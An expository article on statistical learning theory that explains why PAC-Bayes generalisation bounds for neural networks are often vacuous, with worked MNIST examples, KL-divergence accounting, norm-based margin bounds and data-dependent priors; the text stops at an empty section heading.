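# Why PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds for neural networks are often vacuous, and the attempts to tighten them

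## What a PAC-Bayes bound says about a neural network

PAC-Bayes bounds are results in statistical learning theory, which studies how well a rule learned from examples performs on new ones. Each bound uses quantities computed from the training data to give an upper limit on the error rate expected on new examples. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning* (Guedj, 2019) traces to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's work of 1984. "Bayes" refers to a probability distribution over possible predictors, which the analyst fixes before seeing the data. Researchers have applied these bounds to neural networks since the early 2000s, but the bounds are often vacuous, meaning that they rule out no possible error rate. For example, a network that misclassifies a few per cent of new images might have an upper limit of 140 per cent. Researchers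 disagree about why the bounds are so high, but they have found several ways to lower them.

### From one predictor to a whole class

Suppose that n labelled examples, such as images of handwritten digits, come independently from one source. A predictor h is a fixed rule that assigns a label to any input; for a neural network, each setting of the weights is one predictor. Its training error r(h) is the fraction of the n examples that it gets wrong. Its true error R(h), which nobody can observe directly, is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same source wrong. The generalisation gap is R(h) − r(h). A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the true error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ chosen beforehand, often 0.05. The probability refers to the draw of the training set. With δ = 0.05, if someone repeated the process on many fresh training sets,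 the limit would fail at most about one time in twenty.

Such a limit is easy to get for a predictor chosen without looking at the data, because its training error is an average of n independent outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far such averages stray from their mean, gives R(h) ≤ r(h) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)). Logarithms are natural throughout. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points.

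This argument fails after training, because the algorithm picks a network for its low training error. The classical remedy is to require the limit to hold for every candidate at once. With M candidates, the limit for each is allowed to fail with probability at most δ/M, so the chance of any failure is at most δ. This method, called the union bound, gives a margin of √(log(M/δ)/(2n)). The increase in the margin is modest for a small class. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives an example with 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, where the best classifier has a training error of 26 per cent and a guaranteed error of at most 32.2 per cent.

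The count is much larger for neural networks. Alquier's next example is a network with 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden units whose weights can only be +1 or −1, which allows 2 to the power 1,000,100 different networks. Alquier prints the margin for 10,000 training images as 13.58, but the figures as stated give about 5.9, or 590 per cent. Either value makes the bound vacuous. With a hundred times as many images the margin would be 59 per cent, still worse than a coin toss. When the weights are real numbers the count is infinite, and log M is replaced by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, which gave the first non-vacuous bounds for large networks, point out that the VC dimension is typically at least the number of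 weights. The bound therefore cannot fall below 100 per cent unless there are at least as many training examples as weights. On MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images of digits, a network with 72 hidden units in its first layer already has too many weights.

Better counting would not help much, because a bound that covers every network in the class must also cover those that memorise noise, and their generalisation gap is very large. Dziugaite and Roy cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which large networks reached almost zero training error even on randomised labels. An older paper, *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*, attributes the looseness of VC bounds to the same worst-case approach, which allows for the hardest possible rule to learn and the hardest possible distribution of inputs.

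### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

The margin can instead vary between predictors. McAllester (2003) restates the simplest version of this approach, from 1998, in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*. Before seeing the data, the analyst assigns each predictor h in a countable list a probability P(h), with the probabilities adding up to 1. This distribution P is called the prior. Each predictor then receives the share δ·P(h) of the permitted failure probability δ, and its margin becomes √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ))/(2n)), so predictors with a higher prior probability get a smaller margin. McAllester stresses that the guarantee assumes no relation between P and the source of the data. A poorly chosen prior therefore weakens the guarantee but does not make it false.

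This version fails for real-valued weights because a continuous prior gives any exact setting of the weights probability zero, and log(1/0) is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the problem by applying to a distribution Q over predictors, called the posterior, instead of a single predictor. The learner chooses Q after seeing the data. For a neural network, Q is commonly a distribution over weights centred on the ones that training found. The guarantee then applies to a randomised network, which draws new weights from Q for each prediction. Here r(Q) and R(Q) denote the training error and true error averaged over Q.

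The word "posterior" is a little misleading. In Bayesian statistics the prior and the data determine the posterior, but in PAC-Bayes Q is unrestricted and the learning algorithm need not use P at all (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020, *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*). *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, by Langford, Seeger and Megiddo, likewise lets Q depend arbitrarily on the training sample.

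What the learner pays for is the distance between the two distributions, which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures:

KL(Q‖P) = the average, over h drawn from Q, of log(q(h)/p(h)),

where q and p are the densities of Q and P. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and infinite when Q puts probability where P puts none. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

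If Q puts all its mass on one predictor h from a countable list, the divergence is log(1/P(h)), the same term as in the 1998 version. If Q is the prior restricted to a region of predictors, the divergence is log(1/P(region)). When that region holds half of the prior's mass, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many predictors the region contains. If a wide range of weight settings fit the data, Q can be broad, which keeps the divergence small.

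*A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) gave the first result of this type. According to Shawe-Taylor's lecture slides, *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, the result bounded the error using the dimension of the space and the volume of a sphere inscribed in the version space, the set of all predictors that make no mistakes on the training data. David McAllester presented more general theorems at a conference in 1998. The journal version, *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999), offers them as an alternative to the VC dimension. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) then gave the statement with the KL divergence.

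### Three forms of the bound

Three of the many refinements of McAllester's theorem matter most for neural networks. Each holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all posteriors Q simultaneously.

The simplest to prove is due to the statistician Olivier Catoni. In the notation of Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, it reads:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ·KL(Q‖P) − λ·log δ + 1/(8nλ).

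Here λ is any positive number fixed before the data arrive. A small λ makes the divergence cheap and inflates the last term. (Alquier's λ is the inverse of this one.)

The kl form, which John Langford and Matthias Seeger introduced and Andreas Maurer sharpened, has no such parameter:

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ))/n.

The lower-case kl on the left is the same divergence applied to two biased coins that land heads with probabilities a and b: kl(a‖b) = a·log(a/b) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The inequality limits this divergence between the training error and the true error. To get an error rate, one numerically finds the largest value of R(Q) that satisfies the inequality, a step called kl inversion.

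The square-root form is what remains after replacing kl(a‖b) by the smaller quantity 2(a − b)², a step that Pinsker's inequality permits:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

Guedj states McAllester's bound in this form, which is the easiest of the three to read. It follows from the kl form, so it can never be tighter.

Catoni's bound is closely related to the square-root form. If λ could be chosen after seeing the data, the best choice would make the bound's last three terms add up to √((KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/(2n)), slightly less than the margin above. But the best λ depends on the divergence, which depends on the data. Alquier therefore fixes a grid of λ values in advance and applies the union bound over it, which adds a small logarithmic term.

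### Why the bound holds

Catoni's form has the shortest proof, which Alquier gives in full. It begins with a change of measure. For any function φ of the predictors, and any Q,

(average of φ over Q) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log(average of exp(φ) over P).

This is the variational formula of Donsker and Varadhan. Weighting each predictor by p/q shows that the average of exp(φ) over P is at least the average of exp(φ − log(q/p)) over Q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the logarithm of the average over P is at least the average of φ over Q minus the KL divergence. The formula therefore bounds an average over Q, about which nothing is known in advance, using an average over P, which is fixed, and the KL divergence.

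Now take φ(h) = (R(h) − r(h))/λ, the generalisation gap on a stretched scale. The formula becomes

(R(Q) − r(Q))/λ ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log Z,

where Z is the average of exp((R(h) − r(h))/λ) over predictors drawn from the prior. The posterior has vanished from the last term: Z depends only on the prior and the training set.

The next step is to show that Z is usually small. For any fixed predictor h, Hoeffding's inequality limits the average of exp((R(h) − r(h))/λ) over training sets to at most exp(1/(8nλ²)). The same limit holds after averaging over predictors drawn from the prior. Fubini's theorem allows the two averages to be taken in the opposite order, so the average of Z over training sets is also at most exp(1/(8nλ²)).

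By Markov's inequality, a positive random quantity exceeds its average by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ, so log Z is at most 1/(8nλ²) + log(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Substituting this into the inequality for R(Q) − r(Q) and multiplying by λ gives Catoni's bound. Because Z does not depend on Q, the bound holds with this probability for all posteriors at once, including the one the training algorithm produces, without any need to count networks.

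The proof uses the prior's independence of the data when it exchanges the averages. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a predictor that was fixed before the training set was drawn. If the prior P depended on the training set, a predictor drawn from P would be chosen with knowledge of the examples, and its training error would no longer be a fair estimate of its true error. If P were concentrated entirely on the trained network, for example, the divergence would be zero. With n = 500, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula would then give a gap of at most 5.5 percentage points for every network, including one that had memorised random labels.

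Rivasplata and colleagues state this more exactly, noting that the change of measure and Markov's inequality remain valid when the prior depends on the data. Only the step that bounds the average of Z uses a data-free prior, and that step also uses the usual assumptions of bounded losses and independent examples. A prior built from the training data therefore requires another way to bound that average. The basic method has changed little. *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* (2026), for example, still starts its PAC-Bayes argument from independence between the data and the variable drawn from the prior, and relies on Fubini's theorem.

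The kl form follows from the same steps with φ(h) = n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)). Instead of Hoeffding's inequality, the proof needs an upper bound on the average of exp(n·kl(r(h)‖R(h))) over training sets. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013; first version 2004) proves that this average is at most 2√n when n is at least 8, which gives the term log(2√n/δ). Earlier versions of the bound had 2n in place of 2√n. The change tightens the bound only slightly but has a larger effect on the confidence. With 10,000 examples, a guarantee that previously had a failure probability of 1 in 100 now has one of less than 1 in 10,000. Maurer considers Markov's inequality the loosest step in the proof.

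### Two worked examples

Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand, with two predictors and 500 training examples. One predictor makes no training errors and the other is wrong half the time. The prior gives each predictor probability 1/2, with λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

The posterior that minimises Catoni's bound is the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies each prior probability by exp(−r(h)/λ) and rescales. For the bad predictor this factor is exp(−50), so practically all the probability moves to the good one. The posterior training error is then zero to many decimal places, and the divergence is log 2, or 0.693 nats. The bound adds up as follows:

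- divergence term: 0.01 × 0.693 = 0.0069
- confidence term: −0.01 × log 0.05 = 0.0300
- last term: 1/(8 × 500 × 0.01) = 0.0250

The total is 0.062, so the posterior's error is guaranteed to be at most 6.2 per cent. This is far lower than the average training error of a predictor drawn from the prior, which is 25 per cent. The prior only had to place a reasonable amount of probability on a good predictor.

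The divergence contributes about a ninth of the 6.2 per cent. The rest has nothing to do with learning, since it would be there for a single predictor fixed in advance. The divergence's share grows with the number of predictors to choose from. With a million predictors, a uniform prior and again a posterior concentrated on a perfect predictor, the divergence is log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, and the bound rises to 19.3 per cent.

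The other two forms give quite different bounds for the original problem. The right-hand side of the kl form is (0.693 + log(2√500/0.05))/500, or about 0.015. From this value, the square-root form gives a bound of 8.7 per cent and kl inversion gives 1.5 per cent.

A simple example shows the reason for this spread. Suppose that the training error is zero and that the right-hand side of the kl form, the complexity term, is 0.02. The square-root form then bounds the true error by √(0.02/2) = 0.10, or 10 per cent. Inverting the kl gives a tighter bound from the same divergence and data. Since kl(0‖b) = −log(1 − b), the inequality allows a true error of at most 1 − exp(−0.02) ≈ 0.0198, or about 2 per cent.

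The looseness comes from Pinsker's inequality, which applies the same limit to the gap between training and true error whatever the training error is. A gap of a given size is much less likely when training error is near zero. For example, a predictor with a true error of 10 per cent would very rarely make no mistakes on a large training set. Dziugaite and Roy note that near zero training error the inverted bound is roughly equal to the complexity term, while the square-root form is of the order of its square root. The advantage of inversion shrinks as training error rises. With the complexity term still at 0.02 and a training error of 3 per cent, inversion gives a bound of about 7.7 per cent, compared with 13 per cent from the square-root form. At a training error of 50 per cent, the two forms agree to within a tenth of a percentage point.

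This matters for neural networks because they often fit their training data perfectly. Alquier observes that the guarantee then shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, provided that the form of the bound can exploit the perfect fit. Even with inversion, the divergence must be small. On 60,000 training examples with δ = 0.05, a complexity term of 0.02 allows a KL divergence of about 1,190 nats, or roughly a thousandth of a nat per weight in a network with a million weights.

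## How the bound comes to exceed 100 per cent

A limit of about 1,190 nats is small compared with the KL divergence that the usual choices of prior and posterior produce. Researchers usually choose Gaussians for both, because the KL divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula. The formula shows what contributes to the divergence and which properties of a trained network would have to be different for the bound to fall.

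### The two parts of the cost

Suppose that a network has d weights and that training ends at the weight vector w. The posterior adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every weight. The prior is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ around some fixed centre w₀, such as zero or the random weights from which training started. Then

KL(Q‖P) = (d/2)·(s²/σ² − 1 + log(σ²/s²)) + ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²).

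The first part, a volume term, is zero when the noise is as wide as the prior and grows as the noise shrinks. When s is much smaller than σ, each weight adds about log(σ/s) − ½ nats for narrowing a wide range of values to a small one. Too much noise, however, ruins the randomised network's predictions and raises its training error, which the bound also includes. The volume term therefore depends on how precisely the weights must be set for the network to keep working.

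The second part is the squared distance between the trained weights and the prior's centre, measured in units of the prior's width. A wider prior reduces this term but increases the penalty for specifying the weights precisely.

### A worked example

In *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, Vashishtha (2026) computed a bound of this kind as a baseline for several networks trained on the 60,000 MNIST images. One network has 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 10 outputs, giving 101,770 weights including biases. The prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior has a standard deviation of 0.048, the largest noise Vashishtha found that lowers accuracy by at most 3 per cent.

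With these values the volume term is 2.54 nats per weight, or about 258,000 nats for the whole network. The square-root form with δ = 0.05 then gives a gap of

√((258,000 + 9)/120,000) ≈ 1.47,

or 147 percentage points. Adding the network's training error of 1.57 per cent gives just over 148 per cent, in line with the 148.2 per cent that Vashishtha reports. That leaves little room for the distance term, and indeed 1,000 nats of distance would raise the bound by only 0.3 percentage points. Almost all of the cost comes from precision.

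A gap of 10 percentage points allows a KL divergence of about 1,200 nats, or 0.012 nats per weight, and the network exceeds this limit by a factor of more than 200. To meet the limit with this prior, the network would have to tolerate noise in each weight with a standard deviation of about 0.89, nearly as wide as the prior. A network that could tolerate that much noise in every weight would have learned almost nothing.

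The bound can exceed 100 per cent only because its square-root form has no upper limit. Kl inversion always gives a bound below 100 per cent, in this case about 99 per cent. This is hardly more useful, since random guessing among ten digits is wrong 90 per cent of the time.

The bound gets looser as networks grow. Vashishtha's baseline bound is 45.2 per cent for a linear classifier with 7,850 weights and 946.8 per cent for a convolutional network with 4.2 million. The tolerated noise was 0.048 for every network except the linear one, so each weight added the same amount to the complexity term and the gap grew with the square root of the number of weights.

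### Choosing the best prior width

A standard deviation of 1 is a poor choice for this network, because it spreads the prior over weights far larger than training is likely to produce. A narrower prior would reduce the volume term. The best width follows from the formula. Let m be the root-mean-square distance that a weight has moved from the prior's centre, so that ‖w − w₀‖² = d·m². The divergence is smallest when σ² = m² + s², and its value is then

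KL(Q‖P) = (d/2)·log(1 + m²/s²).

The prior's best width depends on the trained weights, but the prior must not depend on the data. Dziugaite and Roy, following earlier work by Langford and Caruana, solve this problem with a union bound. They fix a list of possible variances in advance, 0.1·exp(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, …, so that neighbouring values differ by about 1 per cent. They give the j-th value a share of the permitted failure probability proportional to 1/j². The analyst can then use whichever value gives the lowest bound, which adds roughly 2·log j nats to the bound's complexity term.

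Vashishtha does not report how far the weights moved, so this example assumes m = 0.04. The best prior then has a standard deviation of 0.062. The divergence falls about tenfold, from 258,000 to about 26,800 nats, and choosing the prior's width adds about 12 nats. The gap is still 47 percentage points. At zero training error, kl inversion would lower the error bound to 36 per cent.

The formula contains few quantities, so it is easy to work out how much each would have to change, with the others fixed, to reduce the gap in the square-root form of the bound to 10 percentage points.

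| Quantity | In the example | Needed for a gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved per weight, m | 0.04 | 0.0074 |
| Tolerated noise, s | 0.048 | 0.26 |
| Number of weights, d | 101,770 | about 4,500 |
| Training examples, n | 60,000 | about 1.34 million |

A prior centred closer to the trained weights would reduce m. Training that settles in a region where the error changes slowly would raise s. Describing the network with fewer numbers would reduce d. In a real network, changing one of these quantities usually changes the others. The ratio m/s matters most, and it must fall from 0.83 to 0.15. At that ratio, training moves a typical weight by only about a seventh of the noise that the weight can tolerate.

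The number of weights matters less than one might conclude from Vashishtha's figures. Since log(1 + x) is never larger than x, the divergence at the best width is at most ‖w − w₀‖²/(2s²), which does not contain d. In the example, this limit is about 35,000 nats. Adding a million weights would not change it if the new weights stayed where the prior put them and the network tolerated the same noise on each weight as before. The second condition is harder to meet, because noise on more weights usually disturbs the output more.

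The example also gives every weight the same noise, although some weights matter much more than others. A mean-field posterior, which gives each weight its own independent noise level, can leave unimportant weights almost as uncertain as they are under the prior, so they add almost nothing to the KL divergence in the bound.

Sometimes a bound above 100 per cent is the right answer. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with 600 hidden units on images whose two labels they had assigned at random. The divergence was 201,131 nats on 55,000 examples, and the square-root term alone was 1.352. Because the labels were random, the randomised network was wrong on half of the test images, and no valid method could have guaranteed an error much below 50 per cent. With the true labels, the divergence for the same architecture was 5,144 nats, so using Gaussian distributions over hundreds of thousands of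 weights does not by itself make a bound vacuous.

### Bounds from norms and margins

The accounting above relies on a measured noise tolerance. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) instead derives the tolerance from the sizes of the weight matrices. The resulting formula is meant to show which properties of a network control its generalisation gap, and it applies to the trained network itself, without random noise in its weights.

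The link between the noisy and the noise-free network is the margin. A network gives every class a score, and its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4, whatever the input. The difference between two scores then changes by less than γ/2. An example with a margin above γ therefore keeps a margin above γ/2 under such noise, and an example that the noise-free network gets wrong cannot acquire a margin above γ/2. Neyshabur and colleagues discard the noise draws that violate the condition and apply a PAC-Bayes bound to the rest. This gives

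R(w) ≤ r_γ(w) + 4·√((KL + log(6n/δ))/(n − 1)),

where r_γ(w) is the fraction of training examples with a margin of γ or less.

The conversion makes the bound much looser. Discarding draws can roughly double the divergence, and the version of McAllester's bound from which the proof starts has larger constants than the square-root form above. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, keeping the bound on the gap to 10 percentage points now requires a KL divergence of at most about 22 nats, compared with about 1,190 before. The bound passes 100 percentage points at about 3,700 nats.

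#### How noise grows from layer to layer

The next step is to find the most noise that keeps the scores within γ/4 of their noiseless values. The calculation uses the spectral norm of a matrix W, written ‖W‖, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. It also uses the fact that ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, never increase the distance between two signals.

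Take a network with L layers and an input of length at most B. By the time the signal reaches layer i, its length is at most B times the spectral norms of the earlier layers. Adding a noise matrix Uᵢ to the weights of layer i creates an error of at most ‖Uᵢ‖ times that length. Each later layer can stretch the error by its own spectral norm. The error that reaches the output is therefore at most

B·(‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_L‖)·‖Uᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖.

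Summing over the layers gives the total, apart from a factor of at most e ≈ 2.72 for interactions between the noise in different layers. This limit holds as long as the noise in each layer is no larger than 1/L of that layer's norm.

The product comes from the worst case, in which every layer stretches the error by the largest possible amount. This happens only if the signal leaving each layer lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. If every layer has a spectral norm of 2, ten layers multiply the error by up to 1,024.

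The product of norms also has a legitimate function, which is to correct for rescaling. Multiplying a network's last layer by 100 enlarges its margins without changing any of its predictions. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound using the margin alone could therefore be made arbitrarily small by rescaling, and would be invalid. The product of norms grows by the same factor as the margins, so their ratio stays the same.

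#### From tolerated noise to a bound

The rest of the proof is short. A random matrix with k rows and columns and independent Gaussian entries of standard deviation s has a spectral norm of roughly s·√k, up to a logarithmic factor. This determines the largest s that keeps the scores within γ/4. Neyshabur and colleagues then give the prior, which they centre on zero, the same width as the posterior. The volume term vanishes, leaving a divergence of ‖w‖²/(2s²), so the whole cost now comes from the distance term. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap is

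√(B²·L²·k·Π·S/(γ²·n)).

Here k is the number of units per layer and Π is the product of the layers' squared spectral norms. S is the sum, over the layers, of the ratio of the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of all squared entries) to the squared spectral norm. Each layer's ratio lies between 1 and k and is roughly the number of directions that the layer stretches strongly.

The tolerated noise depends on the trained weights, so the prior's width would too, which the standard PAC-Bayes bound does not allow. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore fix a grid of widths in advance and take a union bound over it, as Dziugaite and Roy do. For two layers and 60,000 examples, the grid needs about 31 values, which adds 3.4 nats to the complexity term.

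Neyshabur and colleagues compare their bound with one based on the VC dimension, which grows with the number of weights. Even if the factor B²Π/γ² is as small as it can usefully be, their bound improves on the VC bound only when S is well below its maximum. This requires structure in the weight matrices, such as many similar units or low rank, and they expect no improvement for unstructured random matrices. Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky had obtained a similar bound, with the same product of norms, by a different method. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the revised version of that bound is always at least as good as their own.

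### How large the norm-based bounds are

Neyshabur and colleagues report no computed values. They describe the numerical bounds of Dziugaite and Roy as much tighter than both their own bound and that of Bartlett and colleagues.

The constants in their proof nevertheless allow a rough estimate. It again assumes two layers, 128 units and 60,000 examples, with every other quantity as favourable as possible. Each layer stretches only one direction, so S = 2. The margin is as large as the norms permit, so B²Π/γ² = ¼; with any larger margin threshold, every training example would count as an error. The KL divergence is then about 1.6 million nats, and the gap is about 2,000 per cent. Bringing the gap below 100 per cent would take about 25 million training examples. The gap would be larger for a real network, because its matrices stretch many directions and its margins fall well short of this maximum.

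Dziugaite and Roy computed a related bound during training. It also depends on a norm of the weights, though it does not use PAC-Bayes. This norm, called the path norm, multiplies the absolute weights along each route from input to output and adds up the results. With the usual random starting weights, the bound was vacuous before training began, so they reduced the standard deviation of the starting weights from 0.04 to 0.0001. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen appreciably below chance. The margins grew during training, but the path norm grew faster. Penalising the path norm helped only when the penalty was so strong that the training error stayed at about 20 or 30 per cent.

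Measurements inside networks suggest that the worst case is far from typical. *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (2019) reports an experiment in which the product formula gave a limit of about 10·2^L for a network with L layers, which at ten layers was at least 100 times the observed value. The paper also derives a bound that replaces the product with quantities measured on the training data. One of these is the smallest input to any hidden unit. In very wide networks this value was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which left one term of the bound undefined.

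Vashishtha's baselines support the same conclusion. A theoretical argument in that work predicts that the tolerated noise shrinks exponentially with depth, but the measured value was 0.048 for both the two-layer network and the deepest one. The identical values suggest a coarse search, but even a coarse search would have revealed an exponential fall.

The product has other drawbacks. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) notes that it almost certainly increases with depth, and that some terms in such bounds may be artefacts of the proofs. *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (2020) reports measurements on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, in which the product also grows as training examples are added. But *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) treats shrinking with more data as a basic requirement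 for any bound.

### Noise that follows the network's structure

One weakness of the 2017 argument is that it adds equal noise to every weight. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, let the noise differ between directions in weight space and choose it to minimise the KL divergence. They describe the network by a sensitivity matrix A, such that a change u in the weights alters no score by more than the length of Au. The best noise, up to an overall scale, then has the covariance matrix

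(I + c·AᵀA)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and c is a number that depends on the margin and on the size of the weights. The noise is small in directions that affect the output strongly and larger elsewhere.

Different assumptions about A give different bounds. If A treats all weights within a layer alike, the factor k·log(Lk) inside the square root becomes k², which loosens the bound for wide networks and tightens it slightly for deep ones. If only K directions matter in each layer, where K is the number of classes, the factor becomes K. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, the bound uses the norms of the filters instead of those of the much larger weight matrices.

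Yi and colleagues report no experiments and no computed values, so their claim of tighter bounds concerns only how the formulas scale. If K = 10 replaced k·log(Lk) in the favourable two-layer estimate above and the constants stayed the same, the bound on the gap would fall from about 2,000 to about 220 per cent, which is much lower but still vacuous. Every version of the bound also retains a product of norms. The version with K rests on a demanding assumption, because the condition on A has to hold for every input. The directions that affect the output depend on the input, so ten directions that suffice for one image may not suffice for the next. Yi and colleagues accept that a network whose architecture does not enforce the assumed structure has to fall back on the k² version.

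### Which losses matter most

The KL divergence is by far the largest source of looseness in bounds computed for a particular network. If it were zero in the worked example, the gap would fall from 147 percentage points to 0.9. Choosing a better prior width removed nine-tenths of the divergence, but the rest still accounted for almost all of the remaining 47-point gap.

The next cause is the use of layer-by-layer worst cases, which raises the KL divergence, but only in bounds derived from norms. In the two-layer estimate, the proof permits noise of at most 0.0008 times a layer's spectral norm. For a norm of 2, that is 0.0016, a thirtieth of the 0.048 that Vashishtha measured. Because the distance term is proportional to 1/s², making the noise 30 times smaller makes the term 900 times larger. Part of this increase comes from the proof's stricter condition, which must hold for every possible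 input and not just for most of the training images.

The square-root form has a smaller effect, but it matters once the divergence has been reduced. For Dziugaite and Roy's network with 600 hidden units, trained on true labels, kl inversion gave an error bound of 16.1 per cent. The square-root form would have given about 24.5 per cent from the same divergence and training error.

Taking a union bound over the prior's width barely loosens the generalisation bound. In the worked example, the 12 nats for choosing the width raise the gap by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Preparing a great many priors in advance is therefore worthwhile if one of them is likely to lie close to the trained network.

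## The view that the prior is in the wrong place

The KL divergence accounts for most of the looseness, and it is measured from a prior that the analyst chooses. In the lecture slides *Studying generalization in deep learning via PAC-Bayes*, Džiugaitė (2019) attributes the large divergence in almost all applications to a bad choice of prior. On this view, a better-placed prior would fix the problem. The prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on anything else, including the random initial weights and the distribution that generated the data. But the training examples are usually all that anyone knows about that distribution.

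### A prior centred on the starting weights

In 2001, John Langford and Rich Caruana applied PAC-Bayes bounds to networks with two hidden units and several hundred training examples. After training, they changed one weight at a time to find the largest change that raised the training error by no more than about 1 per cent. They multiplied these tolerances by a common factor and used the results as the noise levels of a Gaussian posterior centred on the trained weights. Their prior was a Gaussian centred on zero. Dziugaite and Roy explain that this method fails for large networks because a single weight often has a negligible effect on the error, so testing weights one by one reveals little about how much noise they tolerate together.

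In their 2017 experiment, Dziugaite and Roy used gradient descent to find the posterior. They hypothesised that ordinary training finds a good solution only where a large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds it. They trained each network on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and placed a mean-field Gaussian posterior around the trained weights. They used a further 200,000 gradient steps to adjust the posterior's centre, its variances and the prior's width, minimising the square-root form of the bound with a smooth loss in place of the error count. Finally, they estimated the randomised network's training error from 150,000 draws of the weights and applied kl inversion.

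The network with 600 hidden units had a bound of 16.1 per cent. Its divergence was 5,144 nats, or only 0.011 nats for each of its 471,000 weights. The randomised network misclassified 2.8 per cent of the training images and 3.4 per cent of the test images. With no divergence, the same formula would have given a bound of less than 4 per cent, so the divergence still accounts for nearly all of the gap between the bound and the measured error. Network size had surprisingly little effect on the bound, which was 17.0 per cent for a network with 326,000 weights and 22.3 per cent for one with 2.4 million.

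The run with random labels, for which the bound was vacuous, revealed a weakness in the optimisation. The best response to random labels is to leave the posterior at the prior, which gives an error of about 50 per cent and no divergence. Gradient descent instead stopped at a training error of 11.2 per cent, with a higher divergence than necessary. The divergences found for true labels may also be higher than necessary.

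Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior on the network's random starting weights, and they report much better bounds with this choice than with zero. They attribute the improvement to symmetry, since swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. A prior centred on zero gives every such reordering the same probability, but training ends near only one of them. With 600 hidden units, accounting for all 600! orderings could lower the divergence by up to log 600!, or about 3,240 nats, but that calculation seems intractable. Random starting weights already distinguish the units, so if training seldom reverses these differences, a prior centred there favours the right ordering.

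A simpler reason is the distance between zero and the starting weights, which had a typical size of 0.035. If training left a weight unchanged and the network tolerated noise of 0.048 in it, as in the earlier worked example, the weight would still add about 0.2 nats to the KL divergence under the best prior centred on zero. Over 471,000 weights, that is about 100,000 nats, enough to make the bound useless. Under the best prior centred on the starting weights, the KL divergence would be zero.

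### The best possible prior

How much could a perfect choice of prior save? Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, build on an answer that Langford and Avrim Blum gave in 2003. Let Q(S) be the posterior that a learning algorithm produces from a training set S, and let P* be the average of Q(S) over all the training sets that the source could have supplied. Then, for any prior P,

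average of KL(Q(S)‖P) = average of KL(Q(S)‖P*) + KL(P*‖P).

The last term is the increase due to putting the prior in the wrong place, and it is zero when P = P*. The other term on the right is the same for every prior. It is the mutual information between the training set and the learned weights, which measures how much the weights depend on the particular examples drawn.

P* is called the oracle prior, because computing it requires full knowledge of the data source. Even this prior can still give a vacuous bound. Dziugaite and colleagues construct a linear classification problem with 100 training examples, in which a few input coordinates indicate the label and many contain only noise. The algorithm passes through the examples once, adding the first to the weights at full strength, the second at half strength, the third at a third, and so on. The first example contributes 61 per cent of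 the variance of the accumulated noise, and the first 24 contribute 98 per cent. Nobody could predict this noise from the data source alone, and the bound with the oracle prior is vacuous. When the prior may depend on the first 24 examples and the bound is computed on the other 76, it falls to about 15 per cent.

This result means that a prior based on where training ends on average is sometimes not enough for a tight bound, and it must then be built from some of the actual training data.

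### Learning the prior from part of the data

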